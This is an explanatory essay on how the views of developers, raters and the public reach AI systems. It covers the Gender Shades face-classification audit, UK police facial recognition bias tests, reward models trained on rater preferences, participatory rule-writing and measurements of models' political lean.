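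More respondents (87%) thought that diverse data reduce bias. Cowgill and colleagues' results support this ranking, since better data did much more to reduce bias than any difference between programmers. Yet only 41% of respondents said that their organisation audits its data for bias. For a company with a limited budget, the experiment gives a stronger reason to start with its data than to expect new recruits to solve the problem.

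The majority could still be right about teams. They were asked about teams that are inclusive as well as diverse, and members of such a team might catch each other's mistakes in discussion, which engineers working alone on an assignment could not do. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign engineers to mixed or same-gender teams that build a system together. With 400 engineers in teams of four, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* was about 0.57 or more. If the true effect were 0.1, about the size of the novelty gap in medical papers, they would need roughly 3,200 teams, or 12,800 engineers, for the same chance.

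## Audits and training data that show whose views reach AI systems

The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment never saw their programs in use, so they had no chance to notice a fault that way. People who argue for more diverse AI teams often cite the case of Joy Buolamwini, who did notice a fault in a program while it was in use.

### How Buolamwini found the fault

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Buolamwini was building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. It tracked them with a commercial face-analysis program. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, her team was ethnically diverse, but the program was so unreliable with darker skin that a lighter-skinned member had to demonstrate the work in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then ran photos of herself through several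 commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They then used programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as male or female. The last column of the table comes from a retest in August 2018.

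| Share of faces misclassified | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

In 2017, Microsoft's program classified 93.7% of all the faces correctly, but it misclassified one in five of the darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would not have known this.

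Error rates for darker women were just as high on the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces, so poor photographs don't explain the gap. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes later experiments in which skin type by itself made very little difference. Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

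All three companies released new versions within months. An IBM scientist told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, and not specifically in response to the study, so publicity may only partly explain the new versions. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the retest. This suggests that naming a company encourages it to act, but nobody had measured these two companies' earlier performance.

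IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only answers in which the program was at least 99% confident. The retest counted all answers and found an error rate of 17%.

### Who notices a fault, and whether a routine test would have

The case supports the idea that people notice faults that affect them. But Buolamwini was a customer of the companies whose software failed, so it is at least as good an argument for letting outsiders test products as for hiring different staff. The developers' own backgrounds did not prevent failures in two of the products. The founder of Kairos said the issue resonated with him as a member of a minority, yet his company's program still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. The Chinese company's program did almost exactly as badly on them as IBM's.

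Routine testing could probably have found the fault. IJB-A, a standard set of test faces, covered 500 people, including 22 darker-skinned women and 297 lighter-skinned men. A program that misclassified a third of those women would have made about seven mistakes on them, compared with two or three on the men. That difference would have been enough to prompt a closer look, but the set had no labels for skin type until Buolamwini and Gebru added them.

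A 2012 study found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that gender classifiers did worse on women. NIST used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. A test can reveal only the gaps its designers look for. Two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 groups, and the designers have to choose which to compare.

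### Face recognition in recent official tests

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, so improvement in one doesn't guarantee improvement in the other. Recognition systems are now very accurate on good photos, but they still produce false matches more often for some groups.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search custody photos. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes NPL's searches for photos of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody images. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Problems arose when the person was not in the database. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user sets the minimum score a match must reach.

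With the minimum at 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Only about 1,600 of these searches were for White volunteers, so their rate is based on very few false matches and the exact ratios are uncertain. Raising the minimum to 0.9 eliminated false matches, but the software then found the right person in only 92% of searches. That rate was 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people.

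Police therefore chose between missed suspects and false leads when they set the minimum score. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the minimum score. They reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing.

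Better software exists. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using an old version, and its maker says later versions are much less biased. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the planned replacement reports that the new software can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that NPL tested a system for live video in March 2026 and found no significant differences at two of the three settings it considered. However, a test with a few hundred volunteers can miss modest differences.

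The gaps also persist in international comparisons. *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 slide deck by Grother, who runs NIST's tests, gives an example in which false matches occurred in 1 in 16 searches for women born in East Asia and about 1 in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that, across seven openly available systems, the group with the most false matches had roughly three times as many as the group with the fewest. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting mostly causes missed matches, while false matches differ between groups even in excellent photos, possibly because the training data included too few faces from some groups.

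A false facial recognition match does harm mainly when people trust it too much. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some British investigators didn't know a match is a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches. More diverse training data would reduce false matches, but it wouldn't make police less likely to arrest people without checking the match.

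### How ratings carry the raters' views

Someone testing a face recognition system can check whether two photos show the same person, but no similar check can settle whether a joke is offensive or which of two replies about abortion is better. Developers train language models partly on feedback from human raters, so the raters' opinions become the standard on questions like these.

In a common method, raters compare two replies, and a second program called a reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices:

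chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 80% of group P prefer reply A to reply B, but only 40% of group Q do. If three quarters of the raters come from P and the rest from Q, 70% of all raters prefer A, and its score is about 0.85 higher than B's. If only a fifth come from P, 48% prefer A, so B gets the higher score and the model learns to favor it, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

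Training then pushes the language model towards higher-scoring replies. A view held by 30% of raters can therefore almost disappear from its answers instead of appearing in 30% of them. Developers usually limit how far this training moves the model from its earlier behaviour, which weakens the effect.

Early feedback data came from very few people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), choosing them partly because their ratings agreed with the researchers' own. Even so, two contractors comparing the same replies agreed only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

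### Differences between groups of raters, and within them

Several studies have found that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked 641 people to rate the toxicity of a small set of posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on these people's ratings would let through abuse of Black people while blocking some ordinary conversation in African American English.

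Demographic differences are less consistent. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 ratings and other responses from a sample of 1,484 Americans that matched the population by sex, age and race. Black participants rated online comments as more offensive than other groups did, as did older people compared with younger people. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, so balancing the raters only by sex would have changed little.

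Members of the same group also disagree a lot. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tried to predict individual raters' toxicity ratings. Adding the raters' gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions. This is a reason to recruit many raters from each group, because one woman or one Indian rater can't represent all the others.

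Most older datasets kept only the majority's answer, which hides disagreement among raters. For the DICES dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and published every rating. If 60 people rate a conversation safe and 63 rate it unsafe, a majority vote records it as unsafe. The full ratings show that people are divided, so a developer can treat that conversation differently from one that everyone rated unsafe.

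### PRISM and larger surveys of preferences

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) aimed to find out which people prefer which replies from language models. Its 1,500 participants, who came from many countries, described their backgrounds and how they thought a model should behave. They then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a reply good, whereas OpenAI had chosen contractors who shared its researchers' judgement.

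The data include samples matched to the British and American populations and link each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Developers can therefore check how a model's ranking changes when they count different people's ratings. But the participants were English-speaking online workers, so the data can't represent the many people in other countries who don't speak English or don't do such work.

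For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, in several languages, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models did. The usual way of collecting feedback can miss this variation. If a model offers a rater two replies that express the same values, the rater can't show a preference for different ones, however varied the raters are.

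They therefore had models generate deliberately different replies, which made it easier to learn what different people wanted. They used this method to collect almost 200,000 comparisons from the United States, Brazil, India, Italy and France, but none from an African country. Developers must still decide how a model should respond when people disagree. It could give everyone the answer most people accept, describe several views, or adapt to each user, though adapting risks telling people only what they already believe.

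### When the public writes the principles

Rating replies lets people influence a model only indirectly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements with broad support, removed duplicates and reworded the rest for use in training. About half of the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible, for example to disabled people, than Anthropic's did.

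Anthropic then trained two small models by the same method, one on each set of principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, people found them similarly helpful, and their political leanings were similar. On contentious subjects, the public's model was more likely to recast the question positively than to refuse.

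The experiment showed that a company can train a usable model on principles from the public. It is weaker evidence that public principles make models less biased, because the comparison involved one panel and one pair of models. The voting method also left out the most divisive proposals. Participants split into two groups with different opinions, so the final list included neither a rule to put marginalised communities first nor one to put individual liberty first. This avoids imposing one group's view on the other, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when those priorities conflict.

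In August 2025 OpenAI published a similar exercise that compared the preferences of more than 1,000 people from various countries with its written rules for its models. It adopted some of the changes they suggested and postponed or declined others.

Critics object that consultation can make a company look accountable without giving anyone else power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much control people gain, and counted consultation on its own as "tokenism". Both exercises were consultations by that standard, because the companies chose the questions, the participants and the method, and could ignore the result. The companies could answer this criticism by committing in advance to accept the outcome on at least some questions.

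### Choosing between staff, data and consultation

Each way of bringing in other perspectives suits a different kind of failure.

| Approach | Failure it suits | What it can leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring different staff | Nobody thinks to ask a question or build a test | Problems of groups that nobody on the team belongs to, or that managers ignore |
| Widening data and tests | A system makes more errors for a known group | Groups nobody has labelled, and disputes with no correct answer |
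| Giving affected people a say | People disagree about what a system should do, or whether to use it | Technical faults that users can't see, and decisions the developer won't give up |

For face recognition, more varied data and separate results for each group are the most direct remedy, and they work whoever carries them out, but they can also create new problems. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied set of faces from Flickr photos without asking the people in them for permission. Someone in the photos could reasonably object, even if the photos made the system more accurate for people who looked like them.

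Even with more accurate software, the people in the British custody database would still have had no say over the minimum score. They bore the risk of false matches, while the police gained the leads. Their consent or a regulator's approval would address legitimacy.

Hiring is most useful when the problem is still unknown, but the patents on women's health suggest that new staff need enough authority to choose what to work on. A company can get some of the benefit more cheaply by paying outsiders to look for faults, as many software companies do for security.

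### Political viewpoints in AI models

The argument about whose views reach AI systems also applies to politics, where it is mostly conservatives who say they are underrepresented. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. As an example of what it is meant to prevent, the order describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and the American Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures of them.

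The order covers only what the government buys, though a company may not want to maintain a separate version for one customer. Supporters can point out that a government is entitled to accurate products and that the altered pictures were plainly wrong. Critics reply that the order is itself not neutral because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology. The order gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to avoid whatever the current administration considers partisan.

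There is good evidence that many models have leaned left. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared their answers with those of 60 groups. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal and well-educated people than earlier models did, and further from those of groups such as people over 65. This fits the idea that raters' views reach the models, although the companies' instructions to raters could have had the same effect.

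Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and placed most of them left of centre. Models that had completed only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, scored near the centre on average, but their answers were often incoherent. Rozado also moved a model to the left or right by training it further on a modest amount of political text, so developers can change a model's political lean.

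Questionnaires are a poor guide to what users see. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave different answers when they no longer had to choose from a fixed list, and that small changes in wording also affected the answers. Few people ask a chatbot to tick "agree" or "disagree", and they are more likely to ask it to explain a tax proposal or help with an essay.

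Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge AI models' real replies to 30 political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. This method is closer to ordinary use, but it measures perception, and a reply can seem slanted either because it is unfair or because it accurately reports a fact that one party dislikes.

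That difference matters because the order's two principles can conflict. A model that gives equal weight to both sides on whether human activity is warming the climate would seem more neutral to some users but be less accurate. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained only to prefer true statements also tended to favour left-leaning statements. They had tried to remove political content from the training data, but some could have remained, so the result doesn't show that left-leaning views are truer.

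Companies now publish their own measurements. In November 2025, Anthropic gave models pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides and checked whether the models helped equally well with both. Its own Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A Claude model graded the responses. All four companies have since released newer models. The pairs came from American politics, so a high score doesn't show that a model treats the parties of India or Brazil fairly.
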